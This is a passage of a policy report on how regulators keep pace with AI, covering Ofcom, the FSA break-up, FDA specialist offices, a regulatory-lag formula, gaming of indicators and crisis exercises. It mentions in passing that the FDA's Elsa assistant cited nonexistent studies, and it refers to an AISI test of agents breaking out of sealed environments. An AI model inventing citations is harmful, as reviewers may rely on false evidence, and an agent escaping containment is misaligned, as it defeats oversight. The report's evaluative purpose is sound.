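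The government also gave Ofcom plenty of notice, first naming it as the preferred regulator in February 2020, more than three and a half years before the Act passed. Ofcom opened a technology hub in Manchester and had nearly 350 people working on online safety by early 2024, including recruits from large technology companies. The rules on video-sharing websites, which applied from November 2020, let its staff practise on a smaller group of companies.

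Enforcement still took a long time to begin:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | The Act becomes law |
| December 2024 | Ofcom publishes its first codes and guidance on illegal content |
| March 2025 | Companies' duties on illegal content take effect |
| April 2025 | Ofcom opens its first investigation of an individual service, a suicide forum |
| October 2025 | Ofcom imposes its first fine under the Act, £20,000 on the message board 4chan for not answering information requests |

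The statute caused much of this delay. Ofcom had to consult on its codes and put them before Parliament, and it could not enforce the main duties until the codes were in place. A new regulator would have had to do the same while also finding an office and hiring its first staff. Once the system was running, Ofcom could act faster. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation of X one week after contacting the company about the sexualised images made with Grok.

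In July 2023, the National Audit Office found that Ofcom had made a good start in preparing to regulate online safety. It estimated that preparing for and introducing the new system would cost £169 million by March 2025. The House of Commons' Public Accounts Committee agreed in February 2024 that Ofcom had started well, but warned that people might not notice any difference for years. More than 100,000 services could fall under the Online Safety Act, many of them small or based abroad. Both reports came out before Ofcom had begun enforcing the Act, so they assess its planning and hiring rather than its effect on the internet.

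In July 2025 the Commons' science and technology committee criticised the Act more than Ofcom, concluding that the Act was already out of date, partly because it did not deal properly with generative AI. Ofcom had explained in November 2024 that the Act covered a chatbot if it searched several websites or if users could share its output with one another. A chatbot that met neither condition could fall outside the main duties, however harmful its answers were. Ofcom had the staff to deal with such chatbots but, like the American vehicle regulators faced with self-driving cars, it had to apply categories that lawmakers had written for other technologies.

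### A break-up: the Financial Services Authority

Northern Rock was a British bank that financed long mortgages with short-term borrowing from other financial institutions. That borrowing dried up in August 2007, and in September customers queued to withdraw their money in the first run on a large British bank since 1866. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which then supervised nearly all of British finance, asked its internal auditors to review how well it had supervised the bank.

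Their report, published in March 2008, described basic failures. Between January 2005 and August 2007, three successive heads of department were responsible for Northern Rock, and some of their teams dealt mainly with insurers. The FSA held only eight regular supervisory meetings with the bank in that time, far fewer than with comparable banks, and kept poor records of them. Supervisors had not analysed the bank's finances in any depth or given it a list of risks to reduce. They had scheduled its full assessments three years apart, the longest interval the FSA allowed.

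Most of these were failures to do routine work well. The FSA had procedures for meetings, records and risk assessment, but staff carried them out poorly and managers did not notice. A new structure would not obviously fix that. In 2008 the FSA began to address the problems without restructuring, by recruiting about 100 more supervisors for the largest firms and setting up a team to check the quality of supervision.

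A new government announced in June 2010 that it would abolish the FSA. In April 2013 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, took over supervising the financial soundness of banks and insurers, and the FCA took over supervising how firms treat customers. The jobs were split because a single regulator was expected to neglect one of them, as critics thought the FSA had neglected soundness. The FSA rehearsed the split for a year by dividing its supervisors into two groups. Most of them then moved to the successor bodies, so the reform changed the supervisors' goals and managers more than it changed who did the supervising.

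It is hard to show that the two regulators that replaced the Financial Services Authority (FSA) in 2013 supervise better than it did. No large British bank has suffered a run like Northern Rock's since then, and banks came through the 2020 pandemic without a crisis. But by 2020 international rules had made banks hold much more capital, and governments supported their borrowers during the pandemic. The National Audit Office found in 2014 that the two new regulators together cost about a quarter more than the FSA had. The FSA might also have achieved more with that extra money.

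The FCA had a failure similar to Northern Rock. London Capital & Finance, which sold risky bonds to the public, collapsed in January 2019 owing about £237 million to some 11,600 people. Elizabeth Gloster, a retired judge who investigated for the government, found that FCA staff had received repeated warnings but had looked at each one in isolation. Many had not been trained to read a firm's accounts. The FCA's main job was now to oversee how firms treated their customers, so divided attention did not cause this failure. The case shows that breaking up an agency can leave weak routines in place, though one case does not prove that supervision got no better.

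### A specialist centre: digital health and gene therapy at the FDA

In September 2020 the FDA set up a Digital Health Center of Excellence inside the centre that regulates medical devices. Its specialists advise reviewers and develop policy, but other offices still decide whether to authorise each product. The FDA authorised about six devices that use AI in 2015, about 80 in 2019 and more than 200 in 2023. The growth began long before the specialist centre opened, and companies were also submitting many more applications. The counts show that the agency kept up with a growing workload, but they don't show that the new centre was the reason.

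In early 2023 the FDA gave its office for cell and gene therapies, which had existed under various names for years, more responsibility and a higher rank. It divided the office into six smaller ones so that more specialists could work on questions such as manufacturing. The FDA approved five new gene therapies in each year from 2022 to 2024, including treatments that modify a patient's immune cells. Approvals depend on trials that companies began many years earlier, so the steady number does not prove that the reorganisation failed. A better test would compare, before and after 2023, how long similar applications waited and how often reviewers discovered a serious problem late.

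The FDA needed no new law to make either change, and companies kept dealing with the same agency under the same rules. The drawback is that superiors can overrule a specialist office. In June 2023 Peter Marks, who ran the biologics centre, approved Elevidys, a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease, over the objections of reviewers in the specialist office. In 2025 two patients who had taken it died of liver failure, and the FDA restricted its use. The reviewers had mainly doubted that the treatment worked, so the deaths do not show that they were right. But an agency that builds a specialist office should decide in advance who may overrule it, and require that person to give reasons in writing, as Marks did.

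### What each route costs and when it suits AI

| Route | How long it took | Main disruption | When it suits AI oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| New unit (GDS) | About a year from the review to the opening | Conflict with departments once the unit asks them to change | No existing agency has the skills, and the government wants tests before it has a law |
| New duty (Ofcom) | Two years from the Act to the first fine, after more than three years' notice | Older duties compete for managers' attention | The harm resembles something the regulator already handles |
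| Break-up (FSA) | Nearly three years from the announcement to the split | Staff are unsure of their jobs, and the successors must share information | One body has duties that conflict |
| Specialist centre (FDA) | Months | Disputes over who decides | AI is part of a product the agency already approves |

Advanced general-purpose models fit the first route best, because before 2023 hardly any regulator employed people who could test them. But GDS's history suggests that such a unit should not go without legal powers for long. The unit's influence is probably greatest in its first few years, when ministers are still interested and departments have not yet hired their own experts, so that is the time to ask for a statute.

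Most other uses of AI belong with regulators that already know the field. A medical regulator understands the harm a missed diagnosis can do, and a bank supervisor knows how fraud works. Giving each of them a specialist centre would cause little disruption, though they would all compete for the same few engineers. A central unit could lend engineers to the smaller regulators, which is close to what GDS did with the driver licensing agency.

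Breaking up an AI oversight body makes sense only if its duties conflict. The United States broke up its Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and Congress gave the two jobs to separate agencies from 1975. Several AI bodies have similarly mixed duties. The EU's AI Office is supposed to encourage the use of AI as well as enforce the AI Act, and the American centre has "innovation" in its name. If promoting the industry began to weaken their safety work, a split could help. It would not help a body that is short of testers, and three years of reorganisation would distract its staff while developers released several generations of models.

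### Regulators' own use of AI

An agency can also change its tools without moving any staff. *Driving Strategic Innovation Through AI Adoption in Government Financial Regulators* (Merlano Porras, Arregoces Castillo and colleagues, 2025) examines how a national financial regulator introduced AI into its own work, such as detecting irregular transactions. The paper does not name the regulator, but an earlier version, *How AI Adoption Can Drive Strategic Innovation with Government Financial Regulators* (2025), says that the agency has about 800 employees and dates from the early 1990s.

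The study uses internal documents from March to July 2024 and no interviews. The documents include the minutes of 20 meetings, ten progress reports, 40 feedback forms and about 300 entries from computer logs. Two researchers labelled passages as sensing, seizing or reconfiguring, then looked for specific routines within each group. They agreed well on a sample of 60 passages, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

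For sensing, the regulator examined its own readiness. In a survey, 82 per cent of employees were confident about introducing AI, but fewer than 30 per cent could use AI tools well. This gap is a good reason to measure both confidence and ability. Only 60 per cent of the older computer systems could supply data in real time. Eighty workshop participants then ranked possible uses of AI, and staff checked these uses for ethical problems before any work began.

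Under "seizing", the regulator tested selected tools in a sandbox with anonymised or artificial data. One tool was redesigned in response to users' comments, and its usability rating rose from 40 to 80 per cent. Under "reconfiguring", the regulator made named people responsible for AI products and data, and created a permanent committee to judge the risks of each model. The committee and the product owners decided which pilots to expand, using criteria set beforehand. Merlano Porras and colleagues contrast this with innovation labs, whose projects often end when the pilot does. They think reviewing ethics and risk during the pilot also prevented a late veto.

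Merlano Porras and colleagues conclude that the regulator had to sense and seize an opportunity before it could reconfigure itself, but the dates on their documents do not fit this well. The regulator announced the new roles in April and set up the risk committee in May. The sandbox's progress report came in June, and the staff survey dates from July. The three activities seem to have overlapped, as Teece says they should.

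Five months is also too short to show a dynamic capability, because the regulator changed only once. Even that change was unfinished. The supervisory handbook meant to record the lessons was still a draft, and the goal of training 90 per cent of employees was two years away. The figures come from the regulator's own records, and there is no comparison to show how much the routines contributed. Merlano Porras and colleagues acknowledge that a single case may reflect local conditions, and call for interviews and for studies of several regulators over time. The study is most useful as a list of routines that others could look for.

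The FDA moved faster and with more publicity. In June 2025 it released Elsa, an assistant built on Anthropic's Claude, to staff across the agency to summarise documents and help with reviews. In July, CNN reported employees' claims that Elsa sometimes cited studies that did not exist. The FDA replied that using it was voluntary. Elsa may save reviewers little time if they have to check every reference, but skipping those checks may let an invented study influence a decision about a drug.

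AI oversight bodies have more to gain from such tools than most regulators, because one evaluation can produce more text than their staff could read. They also face a conflict of interest that the FDA does not, since the best tools come from the companies they oversee. A model might judge its own developer's logs too leniently, and the developer might learn from the questions what the regulator suspects. For the most sensitive cases, a regulator could run an open-weight model on its own computers. Any model might still miss violations, so the regulator could mix transcripts with known violations into each batch to measure how many its tool misses. It would have to repeat the measurement whenever it changed the model, even if the new one was better at everything else.

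## Testing whether a regulator keeps up

Outsiders can test whether a regulator keeps up by measuring how long it takes to respond to a change in technology, and by checking whether it carries out the routines that should produce a response. An agency can open a specialist centre, buy better tools and hire more engineers without getting any faster at dealing with new technology. A disaster would also test the agency, but only after the harm was done, and a long period without one might be due to luck.

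### How far AI moves before a rule takes effect

Regulatory lag is the sum of three periods:

L = time to detect + time to decide + time to take effect

The lag between ChatGPT's release and enforceable EU rules on general-purpose models was about 44 months. Detection took almost no time, because anyone could try the chatbot. Legislators took 20 months to bring a law into force, and the Commission had to wait another 24 before it could enforce these rules, so better monitoring would have saved very little time. Detection was the slow step in the Hugging Face breach, where OpenAI took nearly two months from the first sign to understand what had happened.

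Whether a lag is too long depends on how fast the technology moves. If some measure of AI's ability doubles every D months, then L/D doublings pass before the response takes effect, and the measure grows by this factor:

growth = 2^(L/D)

About 63 months passed between the Commission's proposal for the AI Act and its power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. With an illustrative doubling time D of six months, that is 63 ÷ 6 = 10.5 doublings, or roughly 1,450-fold growth. The result depends heavily on the starting date, and the original proposal had no rules for these models. Counting from ChatGPT's release instead gives 7.3 doublings, or about 160-fold growth.

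Most published doubling times are for the length of the tasks AI can do, measured by how long a human expert would need. The table uses both the illustrative figure and AISI's February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months for cyber tasks. The one month allowed for an information request is an assumption, though the Commission sent its first requests three weeks after gaining the power to enforce them.

| Response | Lag | Growth if D = 6 months | Growth if D = 4.7 months |
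|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, from proposal to enforcement | 63 months | 1,450-fold (10.5 doublings) | 10,800-fold (13.4 doublings) |
| AI Omnibus, from proposal to entry into force | 8 months | 2.5-fold (1.3 doublings) | 3.3-fold (1.7 doublings) |
| Quick delegated act | 6 months | 2-fold (1 doubling) | 2.4-fold (1.3 doublings) |
| Information request | 1 month | 1.12-fold (0.17 doublings) | 1.16-fold (0.21 doublings) |

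The figure of 10,800 extends a recent trend too far back, because AISI's estimate covers only the period since late 2024. METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days for software tasks since 2019. At that rate, the AI Act's 63 months included just under ten doublings, or about 900-fold growth.

The recent rate is more relevant to a rule that officials start writing now, and the estimated doubling time of 4.7 months may already be too long. If the correction for AISI's larger token budget applies to the whole estimate, the doubling time falls to about three months, and even a quick delegated act arrives two doublings late.

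For a given lag, halving the doubling time squares the growth factor. During a one-year lag, ability grows fourfold if it doubles every six months and 16-fold if it doubles every three. To respond within one doubling at AISI's February rate, a regulator would have to detect, decide and act in less than five months. Almost no statute or typical delegated act could meet that deadline, but guidance, information requests and triggers agreed in advance could.

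Regulators face a similar deadline because of open-weight models. In AISI's comparison, abilities took four to seven months to reach these models. Once an ability does, a rule about how developers control access to their own models can no longer contain it.

### Why a doubling in task length is not a doubling in risk

The arithmetic is exact, but task length is a rough measure of ability and a poor measure of danger. The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are self-contained problems, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark. Models do worse on messier work. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When it expanded the set in January 2026, it had measured how long people took on only five of the 31 longest tasks.

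Equal numbers of doublings do not mean equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

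The growth rate of the time horizon seems more reliable than its level. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could change the task lengths by a factor of 2.3. The lag formula uses only the doubling time, so it should be less affected by such errors. However, ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would distort the doubling time too.

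Commentators disagree about what the trend means outside the tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If Naam is right, the formula overstates how far a regulator falls behind on practical abilities.

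*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment which found that capabilities were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. The assessment used a composite index of test scores, so its result does not translate directly into task length. If ability used to double every six months, for example, that range would imply between sixfold and 64-fold growth over a one-year lag. A regulator that published a single number would hide nearly all of that uncertainty. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

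Even a perfect measure of a model's ability would not measure its risk, because harm also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards it has and how well the targets defend themselves. Risk can also jump while the length of tasks a model can complete grows smoothly. For example, a model that can carry out nine of the ten steps of an attack may be nearly harmless until it can carry out the tenth. The formula is best for comparing one legal instrument with another, or an agency's speed this year with its speed last year.

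### Four indicators and how to game them

A short lag may reflect luck or an easy case, so a regulator also needs evidence about its routines. Kattel suggests asking, for instance, whether an organisation develops its employees' core skills and keeps up frequent contact with outside networks. These are sensible questions, but dated figures are easier to check, because an agency can answer yes to every question without changing anything.

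Indicators are also easy to manipulate. The British government told ambulance services in England to reach 75 per cent of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in 2006 that some services recorded an implausible number of arrivals just under the limit, and that services started the clock at different moments. Any indicator for an AI regulator should therefore have a rule for when the clock starts and someone outside the agency to check the records.

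| Indicator | How an agency could game it | What guards against it |
|---|---|---|
| Days from a model's release to the first independent test | Run a quick, shallow test, or leave difficult models off the list | Set a minimum test and token budget; list every major model, including untested ones |
| Share of rules reviewed on schedule | Approve old rules without looking at them, or set long intervals | Publish the evidence and reasons for each review; have auditors redo a sample |
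| Days that technical posts stay vacant | Delete posts, start the clock late or hire unqualified people | Start the clock when the post is funded or its holder leaves; report deleted posts and check recruits' skills |
| Share of recorded signals that led to a decision on time | Record only easy signals, or answer them all with "no action" | Compare the log with outside reports; require a named official's reasons |

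The METR page can be used to try out the first of these, because it records when METR added each model's result. In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro. METR added OpenAI's model on its release date, Anthropic's after 25 days and Google's after 77. METR says an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, so a result on the first day requires access before release. As of the page's May 2026 update, METR also listed three recent models for which it had no result. An average delay would leave these out, so it is better to report the share of all major models tested within, say, 30 days of release.

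The word "independent" also needs a definition. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a high level of access but kept the right to remove non-public information. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this was to avoid helping other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose these redactions, which many testers might not get. A regulator should record who paid for each test, what access the tester had and who could edit the report.

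Schedules for reviewing rules have a mixed record. In 2007, GAO looked at more than 1,300 reviews that nine American agencies had carried out over six years. Reviews required by law mostly led to no change, while those the agencies had chosen to do led to further action more often. Agencies probably chose rules they already suspected were out of date, so the difference does not show that compulsory reviews are useless. Still, the results show that an agency could review every rule on time and change very little.

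The test for signals should be whether somebody with authority considered each one by a fixed date, not whether the regulator acted on all of them, since many will be trivial. A log would have shown, for example, that no official was responsible for responding to AISI's March 2026 test of whether agents can break out of sealed environments. To check that a log is accurate, an auditor could send in a few realistic reports without warning staff and see how many reach a decision.

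An agency could score well on all four indicators and still make bad decisions. This is partly deliberate, because leaving outcomes out of the indicators avoids the circular reasoning that is a problem for the theory and lets researchers test whether agencies with better scores have shorter lags.

### Rehearsing a crisis

Some routines run so rarely that ordinary records show little about them. Financial authorities test these with simulations, such as SIMEX, which the Bank of England and the industry run regularly. In the November 2018 exercise, 29 important firms and the British authorities spent a day responding to an imaginary cyberattack that disrupted financial services. Participants receive news in stages, as they would in a real crisis, and have to decide whom to call, what to shut down and what to tell the public.

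Ministers need practice too, because they make the largest decisions. In October 2014 the American and British finance ministers and the heads of their central banks met in Washington to rehearse how they would handle the failure of a large international bank. An AI exercise that involved only the engineers at the British institute or the EU's safety unit would leave out the people who can restrict a model.

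Some tests go beyond discussion. In 2024 the European Central Bank asked 109 banks how they would recover from a hypothetical cyberattack that got past all their defences and damaged their main databases. It made 28 of them carry out a real recovery test and provide evidence of the result. An AI oversight body could test its own staff by giving them raw logs from a past incident, without the developer's explanation, and timing how long they take to work out what happened. It could then measure two parts of the lag, detection and decision. The third part depends on legal procedure, which an exercise cannot speed up.

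Agencies can make exercises too easy by writing the scenario themselves, announcing the date and rehearsing beforehand. Outsiders should write the scenario, and some exercises should come without notice, perhaps on a weekend when the best engineer is away. A more serious problem is that agencies find weaknesses and don't fix them. British authorities had rehearsed a bank failure and found gaps in deposit insurance and in the law on failing banks, but had not closed them when the run on Northern Rock began in September 2007.

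In October 2016 the British government held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic, which produced 22 detailed lessons. The National Audit Office reported in 2021 that the government had fully dealt with only eight of them by June 2020, several months into the Covid-19 pandemic. The number of lessons an agency has acted on within a year is therefore a better indicator of whether it is keeping up than the number of exercises it has held.

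### What auditors can check

The National Audit Office and GAO can follow up on such lessons because they have access to internal records and do not report to the agency's head. GAO also updates a list of government programmes at high risk of failure every two years. To leave the list, an agency has to show actual progress, as well as committed leadership, enough people and resources, a plan, and a way to monitor progress.

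Neither body can force an agency to change. GAO put the FDA's oversight of medical products on its list in 2009, and it was still there in 2025. Public pressure has some effect, and agencies eventually carry out roughly three-quarters of GAO's recommendations. But an agency can raise that share by agreeing quickly to easy recommendations and leaving the hard ones open, so auditors should report the most important recommendations separately.

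Auditors are also better at judging ordinary capability than dynamic capability. They compare an agency's work with its existing duties, and British law bars the National Audit Office from questioning the merits of a policy's objectives. The office's favourable report on Ofcom's preparations therefore did not settle whether the Online Safety Act suited new technology. Auditors of an AI oversight body should also check whether staff who found that a rule no longer fitted the technology told the people who could change it, and how long they waited for an answer.

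### The index of city governments

The most ambitious attempt to directly measure dynamic capabilities in government is the Public Sector Capabilities Index, which focuses on cities. The Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose (IIPP) at University College London is developing it with Bloomberg Philanthropies. The institute began by reviewing 54 existing frameworks, toolkits and indexes, and found that hardly anyone had compared them or checked how useful they were to governments.

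Social Europe's *Restoring Public-Sector Capacity Where It Counts* (2025) says the project worked with more than 200 officials in 45 cities. Kattel's *Dynamic Capabilities for Human Flourishing* says it covered 22 countries, and distinguishes three layers. Structural capacity is the money, law and politics that a city has to work with. Organisational routines deliver its everyday services. The top layer is dynamic capabilities: strategic awareness, adapting priorities, building coalitions, learning and experimentation, and reconfiguring delivery.

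This separation would be useful for AI oversight bodies. Assessors could judge the British institute's lack of legal powers, which is a matter of structural capacity, separately from its ability to renew its own methods. They might also look for practices like those in the city examples. Cape Town surveys residents every year and compares the answers over time to decide which services need attention. Durham, in North Carolina, asks staff for ideas and watches similar cities for changes worth testing.

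The Living Library's *Assessing Dynamic Capabilities in City Governments* describes a four-stage assessment meant to be both rigorous and practical for city staff. The project has applied it to a selected sample and leaves an index of thousands of cities for future work. A method that relies on long conversations with officials may not work at that scale. If the project replaces the conversations with a questionnaire, cities will learn which answers raise their scores, so assessors would need to ask for dated documents and interview people outside city hall.

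The index has not yet shown that cities with higher scores adapt faster or serve residents better. The sample may also make the method look better than it is, because cities that agree to take part are probably more interested in reform than most. Bloomberg Philanthropies is helping to develop the index and also supports innovation teams in many cities, including Durham's, so the index could make its own programmes look good. Kattel also treats residents' ability to act and connect with one another as both a result and a source of innovation. Counting that ability as part of a city's capability would reintroduce the circularity that measuring a city's routines should avoid.

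Researchers could eventually compare the scores of thousands of cities with later results. Only about a dozen AI institutes exist, and their powers differ greatly, so ranking them would mean little. Each institute could still publish the same indicators every year and invite staff from an institute abroad to check its records and write its next crisis exercise.
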